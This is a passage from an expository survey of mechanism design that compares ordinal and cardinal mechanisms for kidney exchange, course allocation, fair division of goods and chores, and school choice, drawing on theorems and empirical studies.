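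Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo are patients with donors a, b and c and have the same rankings as in the office example, with a patient's own donor standing for no transplant. Only two of them can exchange donors. The example is symmetric, so we can assume the mechanism chooses Ann and Ben, which gives Ann her first choice and Ben his second. If Ann reports c as unacceptable, the mechanism must still give her b, or she would gain by claiming to accept c. Ben can then get his first choice by reporting a as unacceptable, because the only exchange left is between him and Cleo. Strategyproofness, efficiency and individual rationality are therefore incompatible, as Nicolò and Rodríguez-Álvarez found in 2012.

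The conflict disappears if patients care only about whether a kidney is compatible. Such *dichotomous* preferences divide outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and patients are indifferent between outcomes in the same group. We can rescale the two utilities to 1 and 0, so expected utility is the probability of an acceptable outcome. A ranking then contains the same information as utilities. Any two lotteries can be compared by stochastic dominance, all versions of strategyproofness for lotteries are equivalent, and SD-efficiency is equivalent to ex-ante efficiency.

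In *Strategyproof Voluntary Pairwise Exchange with Dichotomous Preferences*, Tsukamoto (2026) credits this approach to Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2004), who studied lotteries in two-sided matching, and to Roth, Sönmez and Ünver (2005), who proposed the *priority mechanism* for kidney exchange. The priority mechanism goes through the patients in a fixed order. It guarantees a patient a transplant if some set of exchanges covers her and everyone already guaranteed one, and otherwise skips her.

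The result is efficient because the mechanism never passes over a patient it could have added. The mechanism is also strategyproof. Suppose Ann gets nothing by being truthful but could get a compatible kidney by lying. The exchanges chosen when she is truthful do not involve her, so they are also possible when she lies. The exchanges chosen when she lies give her a kidney she really can accept, so they are also possible when she is truthful. Both sets of exchanges are therefore possible in both cases, and they cover different patients. The mechanism would have to choose the first set in one case and the second in the other, which it cannot do because the order of priority is the same.

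Drawing the order at random makes the mechanism fair, since two patients with the same possible partners then have the same chance of being matched. This loses no efficiency here, although it can when random priority assigns single objects. By a classical result in graph theory, all efficient sets of pairwise exchanges match the same number of patients. The patients' chances therefore add up to the largest possible total, so one patient's chance can rise only if another's falls.

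In the example, if Ann, Ben and Cleo find each other's donors equally acceptable, each gets a kidney with probability 2/3. If Ben reports Ann's donor as unacceptable, only Cleo can exchange with him, and he gets a kidney only if he comes before Ann in the order. This lowers his chance to 1/2, whereas the same lie helped him when he had a favourite.

Tsukamoto shows that every strategyproof and efficient mechanism closely resembles the priority mechanism if it meets two further conditions. First, the outcome for the remaining patients must not change if some matched pairs have their operations and leave, which matters because hospitals cannot carry out all the operations at once. Second, a patient must never lose by bringing an additional donor. Some other mechanisms also meet these conditions, but the priority mechanism always uses a single order to decide between patients. Programmes in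 the United States have moved on to longer exchanges and chains, but Tsukamoto names France, Italy, Sweden and India as countries where pairwise exchange remains relevant.

Yes-or-no preferences also remove the conflict for people who own several objects. Aziz (2019), in *Strategyproof Multi-Item Exchange Under Single-Minded Dichotomous Preferences*, studies people who each want one of several target bundles, as in exchanges of more than one organ. He finds strategyproof mechanisms that are efficient within the limits the organiser sets, such as a maximum cycle length. The argument for the priority mechanism suggests why, since it holds for any fixed set of possible exchanges as long as people who do not get a target bundle keep what they brought. Aziz also proves impossibility results for looser participation conditions.

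Fairness is harder to combine with efficiency when longer cycles are allowed, because efficient outcomes may then satisfy different numbers of people. For example, if Ann can exchange either with Dan alone or in a cycle with Ben and Cleo, both exchanges are efficient, but the first matches two patients and the second matches three. The argument that random priority is ex-ante efficient therefore no longer applies.

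Whether kidney patients have yes-or-no preferences is a medical question as well as a modelling choice. Tsukamoto notes that patients may care about travel or the risks of shipping an organ. The priority mechanism can handle these concerns if their only effect is to make some exchanges unacceptable. If patients also prefer one acceptable kidney to another, the example of Ann, Ben and Cleo applies again, even with only two grades of acceptable kidney.

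## How much welfare and fairness truthful mechanisms can guarantee

An impossibility theorem shows that every truthful mechanism sometimes misses a goal, but not by how much. Zhou's theorem would matter little if some truthful mechanism always came within 1% of an efficient assignment. Measuring the shortfall also lets us compare the two preference models more finely, by how much closer a truthful mechanism gets to the goal when it collects utilities rather than only rankings.

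### Adding up utilities

One natural goal is to maximize total utility. Since the scale of each agent's utilities is arbitrary, we need a convention for adding them up. Otherwise, multiplying all of Ann's utilities by 1,000 would make her office count 1,000 times as much. Under the *unit-range* convention, each agent's best object is worth 1 and her worst is worth 0. Under the *unit-sum* convention, each agent's utilities add up to 1. An agent who likes ten objects equally and places no value on the rest values each of the ten at 1 under unit-range and at 0.1 under unit-sum.

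Without a convention for scaling utilities, no truthful mechanism can guarantee more than 1/n of the best possible total utility, which equal chances already guarantee. Suppose n people all want office a and nothing else. At least one of them, say Ann, gets it with probability at most 1/n. If her value for a becomes a million times larger, almost the whole total depends on whether she gets it. But a truthful mechanism cannot raise her chance, because she would then have gained by claiming the higher value when her true value was lower.

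Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang (2014), in *Social welfare in one-sided matchings*, argue that total utility is worth studying, though they concede that it is a less natural goal when utilities have no common scale. They measure a mechanism by its *approximation ratio*, which is the lowest value, across all utility profiles, of the mechanism's expected total utility divided by the highest possible total. A mechanism with a ratio of 0.7 achieves an expected total of at least 70% of the highest possible total at every profile.

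### Total utility with one object each

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that random priority has a ratio of order 1/√n for n agents and n objects, under either convention. No truthful mechanism achieves a better order, even if it collects utilities, and neither does any ordinal mechanism, even if it is not truthful.

To see why random priority does this well, suppose that all utilities are close to 0 or 1, which is its worst case under the unit-range convention. Let k be the number of agents who get an object worth about 1 to them in the best assignment. Each pick leaves at most two of these agents unable to get that object later, the one who picks and the one whose object she takes. After l picks, at least k − 2l of these agents are still waiting and their objects are still available, so with probability at least (k − 2l)/n the next agent to pick is one of them and gets about 1. Over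 the first k/2 picks, this adds up to about k²/(4n). The total is also at least 1, because the first agent gets her favourite object. The share of the best total is therefore at least the larger of 1/k and k/(4n), which is never below 1/(2√n).

An example shows why ordinal mechanisms cannot do much better. Suppose 100 people rank 100 objects the same way. Ninety-one value only the first object. Of the other nine, one values the first two objects at almost 1, another the first three, and so on up to the first ten. An ordinal mechanism that treats everyone alike has to give them all equal chances at every object, so the expected total value is about (91 + 2 + 3 + … + 10)/100, or 1.45. Giving each of the first ten objects to someone who values it produces about 10. Treating people unequally does not help, because shuffling them at random before running a mechanism never lowers its ratio.

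A mechanism that collects utilities could identify the people with broad tastes, so the limit for cardinal mechanisms needs another example. Suppose there are 10,000 objects, 9,900 ordinary agents and 100 specialists. An ordinary agent values object 1 at 1, each of the next 100 objects at about 0.02, and the rest at almost nothing. Each specialist values a different one of those 100 objects at 1, and values object 1 and the other 99 at about 0.02. The highest possible total utility is about 101.

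If one specialist had ordinary tastes instead, 9,901 people would have the same utilities. Together they could get at most 1 + 100 × 0.02 = 3, so each would expect at most about 0.0003. Any of them could pretend to be the specialist. For this lie not to benefit them, a specialist's chance p of getting her special object must satisfy 0.02p ≤ 0.0003, so p is at most about 1.5%. The 100 special objects then contribute at most 100 × (0.015 + 0.02) = 3.5 to the total, and object 1 contributes at most 1. A truthful mechanism therefore achieves a total utility of at most about 4.5 out of 101.

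This argument limits cardinal mechanisms without showing that they must ignore intensities, and with three agents they can in fact do better than ordinal ones. The best ratio for an ordinal mechanism is then 2/3. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues describe a truthful cardinal mechanism that draws one agent at random and asks for her value v for her middle object, on a scale from 0 to 1. She gets her best, middle and worst objects with probabilities

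(6 − 2v³)/8, (1 + 3v²)/8 and (1 − 3v² + 2v³)/8.

The other two then pick in random order. If the first agent reports r instead of v, her expected utility is (6 − 2r³ + v(1 + 3r²))/8. The derivative with respect to r is 6r(v − r)/8, so truth-telling is best.

Suppose all three rank the offices a, b, c, and Ann values b at almost 1 while Ben and Cleo value it at almost 0. The best total is about 2. Equal chances give about 1.33, and the cardinal mechanism gives about 1.46. Across all profiles, the cardinal mechanism guarantees 0.699 of the best total. Collecting intensities can therefore improve the guarantee for total utility, but by no more than a constant factor, however many agents there are.

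### What probabilistic serial secures

Probabilistic serial uses only rankings, so it also cannot guarantee more than a share of order 1/√n of the best total welfare. *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* credits Zhang (2022) with proving that it guarantees a share of this order.

The same paper proves a much better bound for *Nash welfare*, the geometric mean of the agents' utilities. Rescaling one agent's utilities changes the Nash welfare of every assignment by the same factor, so the agents' utilities don't need a common scale, though they do need a meaningful zero. Probabilistic serial always achieves at least 1/(ln n + 1) of the highest possible Nash welfare, or about 18% with 100 agents. No other assignment can therefore multiply everyone's utility by more than ln n + 1, since the geometric mean would rise by at least as much. In examples by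 Immorlica and colleagues (2017), everyone could gain by a factor of order ln n, so the bound is tight up to a constant factor.

If agents report their utilities honestly, an algorithm in the same paper quickly finds an envy-free assignment, and no other assignment can improve everyone's utility by more than a factor of about 1.44. The algorithm's advantage over probabilistic serial grows with n, but neither procedure is truthful, so we cannot infer from this comparison what a truthful cardinal mechanism could achieve.

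Under probabilistic serial, when each agent gets one object, an agent can multiply her expected utility by at most 1.5 by lying (Wang, Wei and Zhang, 2024). When agents share divisible goods and can receive any amount, the limit is 2. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) shows that c agents who lie together can each multiply their utility by a factor close to c + 1.

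### A benchmark for each agent

One agent can get almost nothing even when total utility is high. Abebe, Cole and colleagues (2019), in *A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching*, therefore compare each agent's utility with her own benchmark, which is her utility under the Nash bargaining solution. This is the random assignment that maximises the product of all agents' gains over an equal chance of each item. Rescaling or shifting an agent's utilities does not change this assignment, so finding it requires no normalisation. A mechanism's approximation factor, β, is the largest ratio, over all agents and utility profiles, of an agent's benchmark utility to her utility under the mechanism.

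Every ordinal mechanism falls short of the benchmark by a factor of at least n − 1 in the worst case. Suppose nine of ten people like object a best, and each has a different second choice. Ann values her second choice at almost nothing, while the other eight value theirs at almost 1. The tenth, Dan, values everything except a at about 1. In the benchmark, Ann gets a, the eight get their second choices, Dan gets Ann's second choice, and everyone's utility is about 1. As noted earlier, an ordinal mechanism may give Ann only a 1/9 chance of a, which leaves her with a utility of about 1/9. Total utility can still be high, since drawing lots for a among the nine and giving the losers their second choices secures about 9.1 out of 10.

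Abebe and colleagues do better by adapting the *partial allocation* mechanism of Cole and colleagues (2013). This mechanism finds the assignment with the highest product of utilities, then gives each agent her lottery with probability f and nothing otherwise. For Ann, f is the product of the others' utilities in this assignment divided by the product they would have without her. Her utility times f is therefore the product of everyone's utilities divided by a number she cannot influence, so she wants the mechanism to maximise the true product, which it does if she is truthful. The more she harms the others, the smaller f is, but it is always at least 1/e, or about 37%.

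In a housing market, however, organisers cannot leave people homeless and flats empty. Abebe and colleagues' mechanism therefore draws half of the agents at random and applies partial allocation to their gains over equal chances. Each of these agents gets half of the resulting lottery, topped up with equal chances until her probabilities add up to 1. There is enough of every object for this because the other half of the agents are still waiting. The mechanism then repeats the procedure with those agents and what is left of the objects. An agent's report affects neither when she is drawn nor what is available then, so truth-telling is still best.

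This mechanism is off by at most 4eρ, where ρ measures how much an agent's benchmark utility can fall when others leave the market. Losing competitors can hurt an agent. For example, suppose Ann values a at 1 and b at 2, Ben values b at 2 and c at 1, and Cleo values only c, at 1. If we maximise the product of their utilities, Ann gets a, Ben gets b and Cleo gets c. If Cleo leaves, c becomes available to Ben, so the solution splits b equally between Ann and Ben, and Ben's utility falls from 2 to 1.5.

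In the worst case, ρ is of order at most 2^(2√log n), which grows more slowly than any power of n. For this benchmark, the gap between mechanisms that use rankings and those that use utilities therefore grows without limit. In experiments by Abebe and colleagues, ρ never exceeded 1, and a value of 1 would make the factor about 10.9. Even then, the proof shows an advantage over ordinal mechanisms only with 12 or more agents. Zhou's theorem rules out a factor of 1, but the best truthful mechanism's factor could still lie anywhere in a wide range.

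### Fair shares of goods

When agents with additive values divide several goods, we can measure fairness by the fraction of their maximin share that each agent is guaranteed. As shown earlier, truthful mechanisms without lotteries guarantee very little, and giving everything to one agent chosen at random is fair only on average. Researchers therefore look for randomised mechanisms that are *truthful in expectation* (strategyproof for agents who maximise expected utility) and that give every agent a good fraction of their maximin share in every allocation the lottery can produce.

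Additive values help because an agent's expected utility then depends only on her chance of each good, not on which goods come together. An organiser can first choose chances that make truth-telling best, then look for a lottery with those chances in which every outcome is reasonably fair. The simplest choice is to give each of the n agents a 1/n chance of every good. Bu and Tao (2025) used these chances to guarantee 1/n of the maximin share. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag, 2026) proves that no lottery with these chances can guarantee more.

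A better guarantee comes from a serial-quota mechanism in which each agent picks one good and the last agent also gets all the leftovers. Placing the agents in a circle and choosing the first one at random keeps the mechanism truthful, but one agent still gets all the leftovers. Babaioff and colleagues leave each agent's overall chance of getting each good unchanged but spread the leftovers more evenly within each outcome.

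When the ith agent picks, others have taken i − 1 goods, so at least n − i + 1 bundles from her own best division are intact. Her pick and a fraction 1/(n − i + 1) of the leftovers would therefore be worth at least her maximin share. Over all agents, these fractions add up to Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is more than the whole, so the mechanism first divides each fraction by Hₙ. Matching the original chances and then turning fractions into whole goods lowers the guarantee a little further, to 1/(Hₙ₋₁ + 2) of the maximin share.

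| Agents | Equal chances of every good | Mechanism of Babaioff and colleagues | Upper limit for rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 21% | 34% |
| 100 | 1% | 14% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 11% | 13% |

The mechanism needs only rankings of single goods. The last column shows 1/Hₙ. Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis (2016) proved that no algorithm can guarantee more than this from rankings, even if everyone is honest. With honest reports of utilities, algorithms can guarantee 7/9. In large groups, the lack of information about preference intensities therefore lowers the guarantees of ordinal mechanisms much more than the truthfulness requirement does.

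Babaioff and colleagues also consider asking each agent how many of her n best goods are worth less than a certain fraction of her maximin share. This raises the guarantee to order 1/log log n, because an agent who picks early enough to get a good above this threshold needs none of the leftovers, which leaves more for the others. However, the hidden constants may limit the advantage to very large groups.

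The improved mechanism is only almost truthful. For a few unlucky orders of the agents, it switches to an order based on their reports, and an agent may then gain by lying. This happens so rarely that the possible gain from lying shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. If the organiser already knew the numbers of goods below the threshold, an exactly truthful mechanism could guarantee 1/4. If we accept near-truthfulness, the gap between what mechanisms can guarantee with rankings and with utilities therefore grows with n. This is unproved for exact truthfulness, because no exactly truthful mechanism is known with a guarantee of higher order than 1/ln n.

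For two agents, Babaioff and colleagues guarantee 2/3 with an exactly truthful mechanism that uses some information about values. If the agents have different favourites, each gets her favourite and a 1/2 chance of every other good. If they have the same favourite, each gets a 1/2 chance of every good. These chances depend only on the rankings, so nobody can raise her expected utility by misreporting her values. The values only help to divide the goods into two bundles before a coin toss decides who gets which. Rankings alone can guarantee at most 2/3 for two agents, since H₂ is 3/2, but the ordinal mechanism guarantees only 1/3.

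### Fair shares of chores

When the items are chores, an agent's maximin share is the lowest possible cost to her of the costliest bundle when she divides the chores into n bundles. A mechanism guarantees a factor α ≥ 1 if each agent's cost is at most α times her share. An agent's share is at least the cost of any single chore, because some bundle must contain that chore, and at least 1/n of the total cost of the chores.

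In *When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) turn two-agent mechanisms for goods into mechanisms for chores by entering costs as if they were values and then swapping the two bundles. If Ann is truthful, the original mechanism assigns her the most costly bundle she could obtain by any report. After the swap she does the remaining chores instead, so her cost is as low as she can make it. If the original mechanism guarantees each agent a fraction α of her share for goods, the new one guarantees that her chores cost at most 2 − α times her share. The best factor for a deterministic truthful mechanism with m ≥ 2 chores is 2 − 1/⌊m/2⌋, which is 1.98 for 100 chores. This is only slightly better than making one agent do everything, which costs her at most twice her share. As with goods, the best mechanisms use only which chore in a group each agent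 would most like to avoid, so collecting costs does not improve the guarantee.

For more agents, *Strategyproof and Approximately Maxmin Fair Share Allocation of Chores* (Aziz, Li and Wu, 2019) uses a serial-quota mechanism. Suppose an agent picks q chores with an average cost of c and leaves s chores for others. Each chore she leaves would cost her at least c, and any division into n bundles puts at least s/n of them into one bundle, so her cost is at most qn/s times her maxmin share. Early pickers leave many chores, so they can take many. With suitable quotas the factor is of order log(m/n), and no quotas achieve a lower order. With goods, the best quotas give the most to the last agent.

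The known deterministic bounds in that paper are the same whether agents report rankings or costs. Lies about rankings seem to be the main difficulty. If the organiser already knows everyone's ranking, so that agents can misreport only their costs, letting them take turns guarantees a factor of 2 − 1/n.

Lotteries achieve this factor even when rankings are private. In *Truthful-in-Expectation MMS Allocations for Chores*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2026) ask each agent to rank the chores from most to least burdensome. They cut each ranking into blocks of n, adding dummy chores that involve no work if necessary. They construct a lottery that gives every agent a 1/n chance of every chore and always gives her exactly one chore from each of her blocks. Suppose Ann ranks the chores a, b, c, d and Ben ranks them b, c, a, d. Ann's blocks are {a, b} and {c, d}, and Ben's are {b, c} and {a, d}. A coin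 toss decides whether Ann does a and c while Ben does b and d, or the reverse.

Nobody can gain by lying, because the chances are the same whatever anyone reports. To bound an agent's cost, number the chores from most to least costly for her. Her chore from the first block costs at most c₁. Her chore from each later block costs no more than the average of the n chores that end with the first chore of that block. These groups of n do not overlap and do not include chore 1, so her cost is at most

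c₁ + (C − c₁)/n = (1 − 1/n)c₁ + C/n,

where C is the cost of all the chores. Both c₁ and C/n are at most her maximin share, which gives the factor 2 − 1/n.

Equal chances guarantee only 1/n of the maximin share for goods, but for chores an unlucky draw adds at most about one maximin share to an agent's disutility. However, equal chances make the mechanism inefficient. If Ann minds only cooking and Ben minds only cleaning, each still has to do the chore they mind half the time.

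By using the size of the costs, Lin and colleagues reduce the factor to 1.97 for any number of agents, and a refinement reduces it to 1.875. The hardest cases involve agents for whom a few chores are very costly. The mechanism can pair two such agents and randomly choose one to avoid her very costly chores but take more of the others, while the other agent does the reverse. Overall, each agent still has a 1/n chance of getting each chore.

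| Agents | Factor achieved | No truthful-in-expectation mechanism can get below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| 3 | 3/2 | 8/7 |
| 4 or more | 1.875 | 13/12 |

Mechanisms that use only rankings already guarantee a factor below 2, so knowing the costs can improve the guarantee by at most a constant factor. Even this improvement may not require the costs. Algorithms that are given honest rankings achieve 8/5, so rankings contain enough information to match 1.875, though the truthfulness requirement might still prevent an ordinal mechanism from doing so.

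### The total cost of chores

Truthful mechanisms do much worse if the goal is a low total cost. Li and colleagues consider two agents who can share each chore in any proportion, with each agent's costs scaled to add up to 1. They prove that under any truthful mechanism, the ratio of the total cost to the lowest possible total can be arbitrarily large. Collecting costs rather than rankings doesn't help, because neither kind of truthful mechanism can guarantee a limit on this ratio. The ratio can be large even when the inefficiency is small, because the lowest possible total can be close to zero.

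Mechanisms that use only rankings can also be inefficient when each agent does exactly one chore. *Tight Efficiency Bounds* shows that, if all costs are positive, no assignment can reduce everyone's expected cost by more than a factor of n compared with probabilistic serial. In some examples, another assignment reduces everyone's cost by a factor of at least n/4, whereas the corresponding factor for goods was only ln n + 1. A version of the pseudomarket for chores is efficient and envy-free, but it is manipulable and hard to compute.

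Truthfulness and efficiency are compatible if each agent's disutility from each chore is either p or q and the organiser knows both numbers. As with yes-or-no preferences, rankings and utilities then contain the same information. For any number of agents, Li and colleagues give a mechanism that is truthful in expectation, ex-ante efficient and ex-ante envy-free. In every allocation it might draw, any agent who envies another would stop if one of her own chores were removed.

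## What people can report, and what intensities are worth in practice

The case for cardinal mechanisms depends on whether people can state how strongly they prefer one object to another, and whether assignments that use this information are noticeably better than assignments based on rankings alone. Economists have studied the first question mainly in the laboratory and the second mainly with school admissions records.

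### Putting numbers on courses

The Wharton School used to let students bid for course places with artificial money. Budish had proposed replacing such auctions with a pseudomarket for whole schedules, in which students have nearly equal budgets and prices only roughly clear the market. Wharton students may have hundreds of millions of possible schedules, too many to rank. Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested whether a simpler form of report was accurate enough.

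In 2011, Budish and Kessler ran eight sessions in which 132 MBA students used both the auction and the pseudomarket to get a schedule from 25 real course sections with three to five places each. For the pseudomarket, students had ten minutes to give courses values of up to 100, and could add or subtract points for particular pairs of courses. A computer ranked the schedules by adding up these numbers. Each student then saw up to 19 pairs of schedules and chose the better one in each pair. Budish and Kessler treated these choices as the student's true preferences, and counted a contradiction whenever the student's numbers implied the opposite choice.

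Students' choices contradicted the numbers in 15.6% of 1,661 cases, but in only 7.9% of the cases where the student strongly preferred one schedule. About three quarters of the students contradicted the numbers at least once.

Errors were much more common when a comparison depended on intensities. A schedule with a student's 1st, 3rd, 5th, 7th and 9th favourite courses is better than one with her 2nd, 4th, 6th, 8th and 10th under all additive values that fit her ranking. But if one schedule has her 1st, 2nd, 8th, 9th and 10th favourites and the other has her 3rd to 7th, the better one depends on the values. The contradiction rate was 21 percentage points higher in comparisons that depended on values, roughly 32% against 11%. The schedules in these comparisons also tend to be closer in total value, but the gap is still 15 points after Budish and Kessler control for this.

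The benchmark choices were not fully stable either. Students who got different schedules from the two mechanisms compared them twice, at the start and at the end, and 17 of these 115 students changed their answer. The form had no option for indifference, so some of them may have had no preference. Still, some of the contradictions probably come from unstable choices rather than mistakes in stating values.

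The reports were accurate enough for the pseudomarket to do somewhat better than the auction. Students were asked twice which of their two schedules they preferred, and 56 chose the pseudomarket schedule both times, while 42 chose the auction schedule both times. This is weak evidence (p = 0.094 in a one-sided test). The result for envy is clearer: 40 students envied fewer schedules under the pseudomarket and 23 envied fewer under the auction. According to the reported values, 79 students were better off under the pseudomarket and 35 under the auction, so reporting errors seem to have eliminated much of the potential gain.

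Wharton replaced its auction with a pseudomarket in 2013 and trained students to state the intensity of their preferences. The share who said they were satisfied with their schedule rose from 45% in the auction's last year to 64% in the pseudomarket's first. *Undergraduate Course Allocation* (2024) estimates that a pseudomarket reduces the number of students who envy someone of the same or lower priority by 8%, or about 500.

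Wharton's pseudomarket uses students' reported values only to rank schedules they would receive for certain. The experiment therefore suggests that people can report course values that roughly add up to the value of a schedule, but it does not test whether those values would predict their choices between lotteries, which they must do in a pseudomarket for single school places.

Rankings can be hard to report too. *The Provision of Information and Incentives in School Assignment Mechanisms* (Neal and Root, 2024) cites growing evidence that parents may not know enough about the available schools to rank them.

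### Choices between lotteries

A famous problem devised by Maurice Allais in 1953 suggests that some people have no utility numbers that predict all their choices between lotteries. Allais used sums of money, but we can restate the problem with schools. Suppose Ann ranks the schools a, b, c and faces two separate choices:

1. She can have b for certain, or a lottery that gives a, b and c with probabilities 10%, 89% and 1%.
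2. She can have an 11% chance of b or a 10% chance of a, and gets c otherwise.

In the version with money, many people take the certain option in the first problem and the bigger prize in the second. Suppose Ann does the same, and let her utilities be 1 for a, x for b and 0 for c. Her choice in the first problem requires x > 0.10 + 0.89x, so x > 10/11. Her choice in the second requires 0.10 > 0.11x, so x < 10/11, and no value of x satisfies both.

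Ann violates the *independence axiom* of expected utility, which states that if she prefers one lottery to another, she must still prefer it after we mix both with the same third lottery in the same proportions. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* cites Kahneman and Tversky (1979) and reviews by Machina and McClennen as further evidence that people systematically violate this axiom.

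If a mechanism requires Ann to report x, there is therefore no correct value for her to report. If she reports 0.95, the mechanism makes the right choice for her in the first problem and the wrong one in the second, and the reverse happens if she reports 0.85. She could still choose honestly from a menu of lotteries, but she can't delegate the choice by reporting utilities.

Such behaviour does not affect theorems about deterministic outcomes, such as Svensson's theorem on serial dictatorship, Ma's theorem on top trading cycles or the characterizations of serial-quota mechanisms. It also does not affect the main ordinal theorems about lotteries, including the truthfulness of random priority, because neither of Ann's choices violates stochastic dominance.

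Positive results about cardinal mechanisms are more vulnerable to failures of expected utility. The efficiency of the pseudomarket, the guarantees for mechanisms that are truthful in expectation, and the proofs that continuous truthful mechanisms ignore intensities all assume it. Some of the pseudomarket's properties still hold in a much more general model with continuous and convex preferences, where equilibrium prices exist and no other assignment is strictly better for everyone than the equilibrium assignment.

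Cardinal impossibility results are more robust, because an impossibility on one domain extends to any larger domain. Zhou's theorem still applies if an organiser must allow for people like Ann as well as all expected-utility maximisers. It would stop applying only if the organiser could rule out enough of the expected-utility preferences that the proof uses.

### The estimated gain in Seattle

Eraslan and colleagues estimate what using preference intensities would have been worth to 898 pupils entering ninth grade in Seattle, who were choosing among 11 schools. They compare probabilistic serial with four cardinal mechanisms that maximise the same measure of welfare under different conditions. From mildest to strictest, the conditions are that no school exceeds its capacity, that pupils envy one another only slightly, that nobody envies anyone, and that the assignment is an equilibrium of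 a pseudomarket with equal budgets. Each condition allows only some of the assignments allowed by the previous one, so the highest possible welfare cannot rise as the conditions get stricter.

If capacity is the only constraint, the average pupil gains 0.053 over probabilistic serial, which equals moving 5.3 percentage points of probability from her worst school to her best. Across all 898 pupils, this is equivalent to moving about 48 of them from their worst school to their best. If the assignment must also be envy-free, 79% of the gain remains, or about 0.042. The best pseudomarket equilibria found gain only 0.002, equivalent to moving two pupils.

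The search for equilibria may have missed better ones, because this problem is much harder to solve than the other three. But every pseudomarket equilibrium with equal budgets is envy-free, so even the best one cannot gain more than about 0.042. We could not have known from theory alone whether the gain would be positive. In a 2022 presentation of the project, Eraslan and colleagues searched examples with four pupils and four schools. In some, the pseudomarket gained as much as 0.29 over probabilistic serial, and in others it did worse.

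### How to infer intensities from lists

Seattle's mechanism collected rankings from families, not utilities, but intensities could still be measured because the mechanism was manipulable. An honest list reveals only a family's ranking, but a list chosen strategically, as under the Boston mechanism, also depends on how strongly the family prefers one school to another.

As the 2022 presentation describes, Eraslan and colleagues first use a statistical model to estimate each pupil's chance of admission to each school for any list she might submit, given her priorities. They then assume that her actual list gave her the highest expected utility and find the utilities for which this is true.

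Suppose Ann values schools a, b and c at 1, x and 0. Listing a first would give her chances of 30%, 30% and 40% at the three schools, while listing b first would give her 0%, 80% and 20%. If she lists b first, 0.8x is at least 0.3 + 0.3x, so x is at least 0.6. Her choice does not determine where x lies between 0.6 and 1. Economists call this *set identification*, because the data narrow the utilities to a set rather than a single value. Eraslan and colleagues draw utilities at random from each pupil's set, run all the mechanisms on them, and repeat this 400 times.

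The uniform draws are an assumption, and what counts as uniform depends on how we scale utilities. Suppose we know only that a pupil ranks schools a, b and c in that order. If we fix a at 1 and c at 0 and draw b uniformly, b is worth half as much as a on average. The 2022 version sets the worst school to 0 and makes each pupil's utilities add up to 1. With three schools, a uniform draw then makes b worth about 39% as much as a on average. To test the assumption, Eraslan and colleagues also tried extreme draws. The gain from the envy-free mechanism was 0.045 with uniform draws, 0.044 when they used each pupil's largest gap between her two best schools, and 0.060 when they used her smallest.

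Each pupil's gain is measured as a fraction of the difference in utility between her best and worst schools. This difference counts equally for every pupil, even if one would be content anywhere and another would be miserable at her worst school. Pupils' lists cannot reveal this contrast, because the scale of a pupil's utilities does not affect her choices. The estimate of 0.053 therefore measures the value of knowing how pupils trade off one school against another, but does not show who needs a good school most.

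The next table compares the 2026 estimates with those from 2022, when the sample had 964 pupils. All gains except those in the last row are relative to probabilistic serial.

| Estimate | Capacity only | Envy-free | Pseudomarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.053 | 0.042 | 0.002 |
| 2022 | 0.077 | 0.045 | 0.016 |
| 2022, with 10% spare places | 0.047 | 0.032 | 0.006 |
| 2022, without inferring intensities from lotteries | 0.033 | 0.022 | 0.009 |
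| 2022, relative to random priority | 0.074 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

The gain from the envy-free mechanism barely changed between the two versions, while the estimate for the pseudomarket fell by almost 90%. The gains in the last row are slightly smaller than those in the second, so random priority did slightly better than probabilistic serial. In this sample, the organiser would therefore have lost no average welfare by choosing random priority, the ordinal mechanism that is fully strategyproof.

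The fourth row replaces expected-utility maximisation with the assumption that families prefer every school they list to their default school, and their default school to every school they leave out. This halves the envy-free gain, but the assumption may be wrong. *Constrained School Choice and the Demand for Effective Schools* (Beuermann and Pariguana, 2026) found that parents in Barbados, who can list only a limited number of schools, leave out the most selective ones because they consider them out of reach. Estimates that assume parents like these schools less than the ones they list suggest that parents don't value a school's effectiveness once peer quality is taken into account, whereas estimates that allow for strategic omissions suggest that parents value both.

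The main method has a similar weakness, because it assumes that families know their chances of admission. For *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman surveyed families in New Haven and found that their beliefs about these chances were often inaccurate and predicted which schools they listed. Suppose Ann wrongly believes that listing a first would give her chances of 10%, 40% and 50%. She then lists b first whenever x is above 0.25, but a researcher who uses the true chances concludes that x is at least 0.6.

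### Estimates from other cities

Estimates from New York give a similar upper limit on what intensities could add. Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak (2017), in *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment*, estimated the possible gain from replacing neighbourhood assignment with the assignment that maximises total utility, and found that deferred acceptance achieves 80% of it. Eraslan and colleagues report that the remaining 20% is worth as much to pupils as saving 3.73 miles of travel. The benchmark assumes that the organiser knows everyone's utilities, so no truthful mechanism is likely to recover the whole 20%.

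The largest gain seems to come from using rankings instead of ignoring preferences. *The Welfare Effects of including Household Preferences in School Assignment Systems* studies Manta, an Ecuadorian city that had assigned pupils to minimise their distance from school. It finds large gains from taking preferences into account but only small differences between mechanisms that do so.

Other studies compare deferred acceptance with manipulable mechanisms that collect rankings. *Structural Estimation of a Model of School Choices* (Calsamiglia, Fu and Güell, 2020) estimates that replacing the Boston mechanism with deferred acceptance in Barcelona would reduce the average family's welfare by the equivalent of 1,020 euros. It also estimates that replacing the Boston mechanism with top trading cycles, which is strategyproof and uses only rankings, would raise the average family's welfare by the equivalent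 of 460 euros. The difference of 1,480 euros between the two strategyproof mechanisms is larger than the Boston mechanism's advantage over deferred acceptance. Deferred acceptance must respect priorities in a way that top trading cycles need not, so its poor result in Barcelona may have more to do with stability than with truthfulness. If so, the result is weaker evidence for letting families signal intensities.

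Parents can benefit from the Boston mechanism without being strategic. In Beijing, even a parent who always reports truthfully would lose on average from a switch to deferred acceptance, given how other parents behave, according to a 2015 study by He that Eraslan and colleagues cite.

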